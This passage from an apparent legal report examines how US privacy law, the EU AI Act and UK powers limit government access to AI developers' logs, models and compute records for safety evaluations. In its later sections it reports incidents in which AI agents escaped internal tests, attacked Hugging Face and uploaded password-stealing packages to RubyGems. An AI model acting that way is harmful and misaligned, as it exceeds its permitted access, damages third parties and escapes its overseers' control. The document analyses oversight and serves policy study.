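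*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had required phone companies to hand over records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they were much more revealing than bank records, and that the suspect had not really "shared" them, since people need phones for ordinary life and phones create the records automatically.

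The Supreme Court heard *Chatrie*, the case about phones near a credit union, in April 2026 and decided it on June 29. The government argued that Google's Location History was different because users choose to turn it on, and only about a third of account holders had done so. The Court replied that Google prompts users repeatedly and does not say in the prompt how often it will record their location. It added that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, requires some choice. The Court held that people do not lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

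The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid. The warrant let the police obtain anonymous data on every phone in the area, then more data on some of those phones, and finally a few names. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought at least the last two steps were unlawful because the police chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge.

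These cases also limit administrative subpoenas. Under *Carpenter*, an order to produce documents can be a search of the person the documents concern. A subpoena that satisfies the *Morton Salt* test could therefore be adequate for the developer's own records but not for its users' conversations.

### What *Chatrie* means for chatbots

*Chatrie* did not mention AI. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. No appeals court appears to have settled the question since.

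In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that the third-party doctrine no longer applies to many digital services. In their reading, courts should now consider how sensitive the information is and whether the user wanted the company to have it for the company's own purposes. Chatbot conversations are clearly sensitive. The second factor is harder to apply, because a user who types a question does want the company's system to read it. But the user could argue that wanting a machine to answer a question is different from wanting staff or officials to read it.

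Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental, and notes that the Court has never fully explained why bank records and phone locations deserve different treatment. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, accept that a case about location cannot by itself protect conversations. They rely more on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of messages. This is the better argument for users, because *Warshak* was about words that people wrote and a company stored. *Chatrie* also supports users' claims by listing emails and documents among the things users reasonably regard as their own.

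Some courts have been less sympathetic to users:

- In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal trial judge held that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not confidential enough for attorney-client privilege. Paul Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* explains that the judge relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which said it might disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
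- In January 2026, another judge dismissed a trade secret claim because the plaintiff had voluntarily shared her ideas with OpenAI by developing them in its chatbot, according to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*.
- Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as the lawyer William Fallon notes.

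All three rulings came before *Chatrie*, and the first two were not about the Fourth Amendment. A person can lose a trade secret or a legal privilege by telling a friend, but that doesn't give the police a right to search the friend's house. *Kurtz* is the most useful of the three to the government, but its reasoning is now much weaker. A court today would probably hold that reading a user's conversations without permission is a search, but it would be less likely to hold the same for obtaining a list of login times.

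### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages that people leave with companies. It limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure. It covers providers of "electronic communication services", which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public.

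Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that companies running chatbots are at least one of these and that both prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications. Exchanges with a computer still count as communications, because courts have treated website visits that way for more than twenty years. Courts have also treated search terms and information entered into online forms as contents.

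A developer could cite a 2005 case against JetBlue, which had given passengers' records to a contractor working on a military security study. A federal trial court dismissed the passengers' claim under the Act, holding that an airline does not provide either kind of service by taking bookings online. The Act is more likely to cover a chatbot company, because the service it sells is processing people's text. But the Act protects material held by a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to use it for anything except storage and processing. If a developer's terms let it train new models on conversations, those conversations could fall outside that protection, unless the developer also counts as a communication service.

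If the Act applies, these are the main rules:

| Information | Voluntary disclosure to a private evaluator | Voluntary disclosure to an agency | What an agency needs to compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment method, login times, network address | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as consent or an emergency | A subpoena |
| Other records of use, such as which features a person used | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as consent or an emergency | A court order based on specific facts, or a warrant |
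| Prompts and replies | Only under an exception, such as consent or protecting the service | Only under an exception, such as consent or an emergency | In practice, a warrant |

The Act's text lets the government obtain some older messages without a warrant, but *Warshak* held this unconstitutional, and large technology companies now generally require a warrant. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for users' content, while xAI's refers more loosely to a subpoena, court order or warrant.

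The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records dates from September 2025. Investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, he told an undercover investigator about harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant used that question and ChatGPT's replies to identify the account, and ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, session histories, network addresses and other details for April 2025.

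The agent's application cited the Stored Communications Act, which Pfefferkorn takes as a sign that the government thinks the Act covers OpenAI. She concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application. The FBI later used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, which fits her reading, though that warrant is sealed.

These warrants are poorly suited to a safety agency. They follow the rules of criminal procedure and require probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime, but an agency that wants to know whether a developer's safeguards work may not suspect any crime. Congress could create administrative warrants for AI inspections, but it would also need to specify that they satisfy the Act, since this would otherwise be unclear.

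The emergency exception lets a provider disclose information if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure cannot wait. *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега about a Washington Post investigation, reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who described plans to hurt his former girlfriend. The emergency exception would not justify handing over thirty days of everyone's conversations to help an agency study a model.

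### The same logs in two kinds of evaluation

Suppose an evaluator reads 5,000 conversations at a developer's offices to find out how often the model helps with cyberattacks. If the developer hired the evaluator for its own purposes, the Fourth Amendment does not apply. The Stored Communications Act might still apply, because it also restricts disclosing the contents of communications to private parties. The developer could rely on its users' consent or argue the review was necessary to protect its service.

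Lawsuits may soon test what that consent covers. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that a user suing it had accepted terms under which the company might disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In September, two users filed a proposed class action over outside companies' reviews of conversations, claiming that OpenAI misled them about how private the conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer would be safer if its terms specifically mentioned outside safety evaluators. It should also check its contracts with business customers, which often promise more confidentiality.

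If the evaluator reads the same 5,000 conversations for a government agency, it is probably a state agent, which would make its reading a government search. Similarly, Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Chatrie*, citing *Skinner*, that the government had conducted a search when it compelled Google to look through users' data, before any official saw the results. The search may be unlawful even if the developer agrees to it, because the users have their own rights.

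The agency might argue that the users consented too, by accepting the developer's terms. Lu describes how courts have disagreed about this. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a trial court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his files by accepting terms that let the company access and disclose them. But the Sixth Circuit thought in *Warshak* that a provider's right to look at emails did not usually end the customer's expectation of privacy. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a trial court distinguished between a policy that mentioned law enforcement in passing and one that made clear the company would help the police. Few users would expect "we may share data with third parties" to mean that a federal evaluator might read their conversations.

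The Stored Communications Act would also be a problem for the developer. The Act lets a developer give private evaluators records of who used a model and when, but generally bars it from volunteering those records to an agency. If the developer knew that an evaluator would pass the records on, a court could treat the arrangement as a disclosure to the agency. Agencies already use a similar gap when they buy data from brokers. *Chatrie* did not address such purchases, according to Just Security. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* reports that the House once passed a bill to restrict them, by 219 votes to 199.

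The FRONTIER Act bill does not resolve these conflicts, because its access clause does not mention users' conversations. An IVO could argue that the clause overrides the 1986 Act because it is newer and broader, while a developer could reply that Congress would have said so if it meant to remove a specific privacy protection. A developer that guessed wrong could face daily fines for withholding conversations or lawsuits from users for releasing them.

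Users will rarely be able to object because they will not know about the evaluation, but those who find out can. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes how a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit because the records contained the user's protected legal research. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that in *United States v. Kim*, a federal fraud case the same month, the judge refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI but left the defendant free to claim privilege over particular records later.

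### Monitoring computing power

A government could also learn about AI development from the cloud companies that rent computers to developers, a practice called compute monitoring. Supporters point out that training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which is easy to measure and comes from relatively few suppliers. Reports of large training runs could alert a government to a dangerous project before the developer released anything, even if the developer had told nobody.

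In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses. The rule's AI provisions were based on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump repealed in 2025.

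Lu thinks a government can probably require reports of how much computing power a customer used and for how long. Cloud companies already keep these figures for billing, so the third-party doctrine probably still covers them. But a cloud company cannot use these figures to tell a model designed for cyberattacks from a harmless one of the same size. For that, it might have to examine the customer's training data or the model itself.

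Lu sees two Fourth Amendment problems with requiring cloud companies to inspect what their customers train. First, there is no public sign that the large companies do this now, so a company that began because of a new law would look like a state agent. Second, customers who encrypt their data have a good claim to privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", which protects data from the cloud company even while a program is using it. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase. Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from reading a document if they can translate it.

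Kerr's comparison helps an agency that has lawfully obtained an encrypted file and decodes it, but it is less helpful to one that needs a cloud company to enter a customer's protected system and extract the data. *Chatrie* strengthens Lu's argument that storing data with a company does not make it public. However, the Court was concerned with people's private lives, so a developer's training data might get less protection.

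A cloud company might also have to build a way around its own encryption. Lu argues that forcing its engineers to write this code would violate the First Amendment because code is a form of speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled the issue.

A more practical approach would be for the government to collect only usage figures from cloud companies and send further questions to the developer. The developer could then object in its own name, and no one would have to weaken the encryption that protects other customers. This would work less well if the developer was overseas or had given the cloud company a false name.

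### Safeguards for logs

Even if reading conversations is a search, a court might allow some of it without a warrant. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court allowed warrantless drug and alcohol tests of railway workers, partly because the rules limited officials' discretion. An agency could make a similar argument for a study of a model's safeguards, and would have a better chance if it protected the users. The Stored Communications Act would remain a separate obstacle.

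**Sampling** keeps most people's conversations out of the evaluation and works well for common problems. If the model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of every thousand, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about ten. If the rate is one in a million, the same sample has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and the evaluator would need around three million conversations for a 95% chance. An evaluator looking for rare misuse will therefore usually need a targeted search.

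**Removing identities** from logs is not fully reliable. Software can delete names, email addresses and phone numbers, but people can also be identified by what they say about their jobs, illnesses and families. "Just because you redact someone's name doesn't mean they're not identifiable," the lawyer Phil James says in TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches.

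Chatbot conversations are often longer and more personal than searches. The OpenAI warrant also shows that an agency may not need to identify a user itself, because it can take an unusual prompt from an anonymous transcript and ask a judge to order the developer to name the user. Removing identities is still worthwhile because it stops evaluators from casually recognising people, but the rules should also forbid attempts to identify anyone. If an agency had a good reason to learn a name, it could go back to a judge, as Justice Jackson wanted the police to do in *Chatrie*.

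In **company-run searches**, the evaluator sees only the results, and the company can push back against excessive requests. In *Chatrie*, the police first asked for more data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. But a developer under investigation could miss or leave out damaging material, and if an agency orders the search, it may still count as a government search. This method is best when the agency needs only totals, such as how many conversations the safety filter stopped each week, because nobody outside the company has to read the conversations.

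**A ban on sharing findings with criminal investigators** probably helps most in court. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could not do this without a warrant or the patients' consent, because the immediate purpose was to gather evidence for the police. An agency that kept the right to send suspicious conversations to prosecutors would have trouble distinguishing its evaluation from the hospital's tests.

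Such a bar should have an exception for threats to life, since few people would want an evaluator to ignore a plan for a shooting. Congress would need to define the exception narrowly. If it covered any "serious crime", evaluators might screen millions of conversations for the police. The agency's promise alone would be weaker than a statute, because a later administration could withdraw it and prosecutors might still be able to subpoena the files.

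**Deletion dates** limit the damage from leaks and later misuse, but a court can override them. In May 2025, a federal judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs users had asked it to delete, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). The court later narrowed the order, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved. If someone sued over an evaluation, a court could issue a similar order covering the evaluator's copy.

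The safest course is for evaluators to read conversations on the developer's computers and take away only scores and short notes. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring supporting materials to be kept for five years. If those materials included extracts from conversations, an auditor could still hold part of a chat years after the user deleted it, and the Attorney General could ask to see it.

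## Inspection powers and their limits in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has already enacted much of what US bills propose. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, have outside experts test the models, and fine companies that refuse. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work and gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests many of the same models, but only when developers agree.

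### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office usually starts with technical discussions with a developer. The European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

The mildest formal power is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, the current text of which is on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission can ask a developer for documents that the Act already requires it to keep, or for anything else needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

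Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can do this if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", such as a model's ability to help with large cyberattacks. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries to a model, or through other appropriate technical means, "including source code". It must give reasons for the request.

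Article 92 does not mention model weights, but the European Commission's procedural rules do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, also lists source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. A developer who argued that the Commission stretched the Act by adding weights would probably have a weak case, because Article 92 allows any "appropriate" technical means and the rules require the access to suit the evaluation's purpose.

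The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the examiners' activity. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model on them, but it also removes the developer's best evidence if an examiner opens something outside the agreed scope. The rules do not expressly require the Commission to keep its own record.

In the invented case, the Commission could request thirty days of operational logs under Article 91 and access to the activations under Article 92. The developer could object to the scope, but refusing outright would risk a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

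Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The US Supreme Court required neutral review before any penalty in *Patel*, whereas the Commission both investigates the company and sets the fine. However, a developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision demanding access, and to suspend it while the case is pending. Article 101 also sets no daily fine, so a long dispute would cost less than one under the FRONTIER Act.

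Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as Mishcon's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with some foreign regulators, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that US agencies could benefit. US courts generally do not apply the Fourth Amendment to searches by foreign officials, though they may if US officials took a substantial part. A US agency that only received the Commission's test results would therefore probably not face a Fourth Amendment problem, but one that had asked the Commission to run the tests might.

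### Experts who act openly for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation "on its behalf". These experts openly act for a public authority, so nobody needs to work out whether officials secretly directed the search. If an expert goes too far, the developer can complain to the Commission and rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission.

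The Commission can choose experts from its scientific panel, from a standing list, or through ordinary public procurement. These experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential, and have adequate security. A developer can object that an expert is not independent or lacks the required expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment.

The Commission may have difficulty finding independent experts. It must consider any contract an expert has had with the developer, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous twelve months. METR and OpenAI's three other embedded assessors all have such contracts. The contracts do not automatically disqualify the assessors, but OpenAI could cite one to object to an evaluator it had invited in. An evaluator that wanted to work for the Commission might have to turn down the private work that would teach it how frontier labs operate.

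The American question of whether a private party is really acting for the government could still arise with evaluators whom companies hire. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If such an evaluator also took instructions from the AI Office, the closest European precedent would be *A. v. France* (1993). In that case, a man told French police that a woman had hired him to commit a murder, and offered to phone her and record the call. A senior officer let him use a police office, telephone and tape recorder. The European Court of Human Rights held France responsible even though the caller was a private person and the plan was his. Much like the US Supreme Court in *Skinner*, it considered how much officials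 had contributed.

### Source code and visits to premises

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products built around models, and officials have different powers over each. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models.

| Power | What it covers | What officials can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Documents and information | Must be needed to check compliance |
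| Article 92 | General-purpose models | Queries, source code, weights, access to host computers | Existing information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Article 74 | High-risk systems | Documents, datasets and sometimes source code | Source code only after other checks have failed |
| Article 75a | Mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model | Entry to premises in the EU, copies of data, answers from staff | A national judge's approval, where national law requires it |

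Article 74 is mainly for national authorities that supervise high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, these authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and if testing and the developer's documents have proved insufficient. Those requirements do not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so this power will be of little use before then. Article 92 does not require the Commission to exhaust other methods before requesting a general-purpose model's code.

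The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added Article 75a to the AI Act in July 2026. The regulation put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. For those systems, officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. A company that refuses may face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

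Articles 91 and 92 give the AI Office no right to enter a building to examine a model. But officials lawfully inspecting ChatGPT might find documents about its underlying model. Article 75a allows them to use what they collect for any purpose under the Act, so those documents could probably support a case about the model. OpenAI could reasonably object if officials had invented a concern about ChatGPT in order to investigate the model. The inspection power also covers only premises in the EU, and US companies do much of their model development elsewhere.

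### How far inspectors may go in a business

European courts have defined the limits on business inspections mostly in competition cases, in which the Commission looks for evidence of price-fixing. They have been more willing than US courts to allow inspections without a warrant.

*Hoechst v. Commission* (1989) arose after a German chemical company turned away European Commission inspectors because they had no judicial warrant. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the right to an inviolable home did not extend to business premises, but that EU law protects companies from arbitrary or disproportionate interference. The Commission had to tell a company what it was investigating. If the company resisted, inspectors needed help from national authorities and had to follow national procedures, which might require a warrant.

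The European Court of Human Rights took a broader view in *Colas Est v. France* (2002), holding that the right to respect for one's home can cover business premises. This court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom and Norway. French officials investigating road-building contracts had raided 56 companies on the same day without a judge's authorisation and taken several thousand documents. The court held that French law had given the inspectors too much freedom, but accepted that governments might have wider powers over businesses than over private homes.

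Later that year, in *Roquette Frères*, the Court of Justice explained what a national judge should check before allowing inspectors to use force. The Commission must explain why it suspects the company, and the judge can refuse measures that are arbitrary or excessive. The judge cannot demand the Commission's evidence or decide that the inspection is unnecessary. Article 75a repeats these rules almost exactly. A US judge considering an administrative warrant under *Camara* can ask for more, because the agency must show that the inspection meets reasonable standards.

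In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Commission does not always need a warrant, because EU courts can fully review an inspection afterwards. The Commission had ordered an inspection of the railway company about electricity prices and, just before it began, told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. The inspectors found documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The court still annulled both follow-up orders, because the inspectors had known to look for something outside the first inspection's stated purpose. If they had found the documents by chance, the Commission could have used them to open a new investigation. The judgment would be OpenAI's best precedent if officials used an inspection of ChatGPT to look for evidence about an unreleased model.

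In 2012, the General Court partly annulled an order to inspect the cable maker Nexans because the order covered all electric cables, while the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing only for certain high-voltage ones. Nexans also complained that inspectors had copied employees' hard drives and taken the copies to Brussels to search. The Court of Justice allowed this in 2020. The inspectors had carried the copies in sealed envelopes, searched them with Nexans' lawyers present, and wiped them afterwards.

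By the same reasoning, AI inspectors could probably copy a large set of logs and examine it elsewhere. *Nexans* gives weaker support for taking away a copy of a model's weights, because their theft would do the developer far more harm. If the inspectors could run the same tests on the developer's computers, a court could well find removing the copy disproportionate.

### A shared server and Meta's documents

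*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) is the European case that most closely resembles a demand for a developer's logs. Norwegian tax inspectors wanted a copy of an entire server that three companies shared. The companies objected that the server also held employees' private emails and information about other businesses. They eventually handed over a backup tape, and the officials sealed it while the companies pursued a complaint.

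The European Court of Human Rights found, by five votes to two, that Norway had not violated the companies' rights. It accepted that copying the server interfered with their home and correspondence, even though nobody had taken the original. But the companies had mixed their files together, and the court did not think the inspectors should have to rely on the companies to say which files were relevant. The METR investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem when the company's first selection of transcripts turned out to be incomplete.

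The safeguards mattered to the result. The tax office had warned the companies about the audit well in advance. They could object, attend when officials opened the tape, and expect the tax office to destroy its copy after the review. The court did not require a warrant. An AI agency that copied logs by surprise and kept them indefinitely could not rely on this case. The case would also give it less support for copying users' conversations, because the court noted that no employee or other individual had complained about their own privacy. Millions of chatbot users would have a more direct privacy interest than the three companies had.

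*Meta v. Commission* (2023) concerned a request for documents rather than an on-site inspection. The Commission was investigating Facebook under competition law and told the company to search its files for a long list of terms. Meta complained that phrases as common as "big question" would bring up a large amount of irrelevant material, including messages about employees' health and families.

In 2020, the president of the General Court temporarily protected the most sensitive documents. The Commission then set up a virtual data room, where a few of its officials would review those documents with Meta's lawyers present before any went into the case file. If the two sides disagreed about a document, a more senior official would decide. The General Court upheld the request in 2023, partly because of this procedure. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice.

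The AI Office could use a data room to review logs that contain users' conversations. The developer's lawyers could point out irrelevant chats, and officials could remove names before copying anything. But the users would have no representative there, and the developer might not argue hard for them if disclosure suited it. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so the Commission would have to show that it needed personal data and limit how much it took. A request for every conversation from a thirty-day period would be hard to justify if a sample would be enough.

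### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission learned about last summer's escaped AI agents partly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which told it about their incidents before those incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Later in August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. It sent requests to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

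ECO reports that the initial requests asked about general practices, such as how companies used outside experts and monitored models after release. On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

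Article 91 is seriously limited because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Article 92 would let the Commission's own experts look for signs of other incidents. The Commission could also ask for unpublished evidence, such as METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although some news reports called the October requests an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was still the position on December 6. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but the Commission does not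 need them to ask questions or test a model.

### Whether the escaped agents were only research

The companies' main defence is likely to be that the Act does not cover research. The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). OpenAI's agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face, and lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

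A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This makes sense as policy but is hard to find in the text, because the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on whether it stayed in its test environment. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the attack on Hugging Face was unplanned.

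The Commission has better arguments about models that were already on sale. LawAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI released it on July 9, while the incident was under way. The exemption does not cover tests of a model after its release. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would be easier to prove if the company's risk assessment for a released model should have covered the same danger.

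It is harder to say how the Act applies to the other OpenAI model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI says it never intended to release. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act's reporting duty, so OpenAI had to include what the internal model did. That argument is persuasive about what a report should contain, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the Act by building or testing the internal model, or that the Commission could demand access to it under Article 92.

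Even the reporting duty is uncertain. Developers must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. Stolen data may not count as damaged property. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal passwords. OpenAI did not report the incident, and LawAI thinks doubts about the definition may be part of the reason.

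The companies could also argue that a fine for their conduct in July would be a retroactive penalty, as the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The Commission would reply that the conduct was already unlawful, because developers have had to follow the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025. It could also avoid the issue by focusing on failures that continued into August or on misleading answers to its later questions.

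### Britain's institute works by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator. No Act of Parliament appears to let it demand a model, enter a company's offices or fine a developer that refuses. When US officials asked companies in September 2026 to let them test new models first, the institute had no legal right to insist on access.

In July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill that would give the institute such powers. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025. It would create an AI authority and require businesses that develop or use AI to let accredited outsiders audit their systems. Bills like his rarely become law without government support. The government's Cyber Security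 and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers the network security of services such as large data centres and would not entitle anyone to test what a model can do.

Other British regulators have some relevant powers. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require companies to demonstrate how their algorithms work, and the data protection regulator can investigate how a developer uses personal data. Both regulators could examine parts of a chatbot service, but they could not easily use these powers to find out whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon.

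If Parliament gives the institute inspection powers, the Human Rights Act 1998 will require the institute to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. *Colas Est* and *Bernh Larsen* will therefore be relevant in British courts. Today's voluntary tests raise fewer problems, because a company that agrees to a test can hardly complain that the test intrudes on its own privacy.

### The skilled person model

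British financial regulators can use private experts in a way that would suit AI well. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. A regulator might order a report if it doubted that a bank's checks for money laundering worked.

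The regulator decides what the report should cover. It can appoint the expert itself, or let the firm appoint someone whom the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm pays in either case, and both the firm and its suppliers, such as a company that runs its computer systems, must help the expert. The expert can talk directly to the regulator, and a court can treat a refusal to comply as contempt.

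This power could be adapted to AI and used in the hypothetical case. A regulator would ask whether a particular model had tried to escape its test environment in the past thirty days, and the developer would propose a suitable evaluator. If the regulator approved, the evaluator would examine the logs and activations and report to both the regulator and the developer. The regulator would not need hundreds of its own specialists, and it could reject an evaluator that depended on the developer for most of its income. A cloud provider that held the logs would also have to cooperate.

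Unlike an IVO, the licensed auditor in the FRONTIER Act, a skilled person reports only when the regulator orders a report on a particular question. The British method gives a company more certainty about the scope of each examination, but it depends on the regulator noticing that something might be wrong.

The expert's legal status can still cause disputes. In *Holmcroft Properties v. KPMG* (2018), Barclays had agreed with the financial regulator to compensate businesses to which it had mis-sold complex financial products. With the regulator's approval, it appointed the accounting firm KPMG as a skilled person to check that its offers were fair. A customer said KPMG had treated it unfairly and asked for judicial review, in which a court examines the lawfulness of a public body's decisions. The Court of Appeal held that KPMG's work was not public enough to be reviewed in this way, even though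 the regulator had required its appointment. The case was about compensation, not a search, but it suggests that a British court might treat an AI evaluator as private where *Skinner* would support treating it as public. Parliament could settle the question by requiring the evaluator to respect Convention rights as a public authority would.

Making foreign developers comply would be harder. A bank that ignores a British regulator can lose its permission to do business, but an AI company needs no permission to offer a chatbot in Britain. A new law would need some other sanction, such as a fine based on worldwide turnover or a power to restrict the product, both of which are available to the EU but not to the institute.
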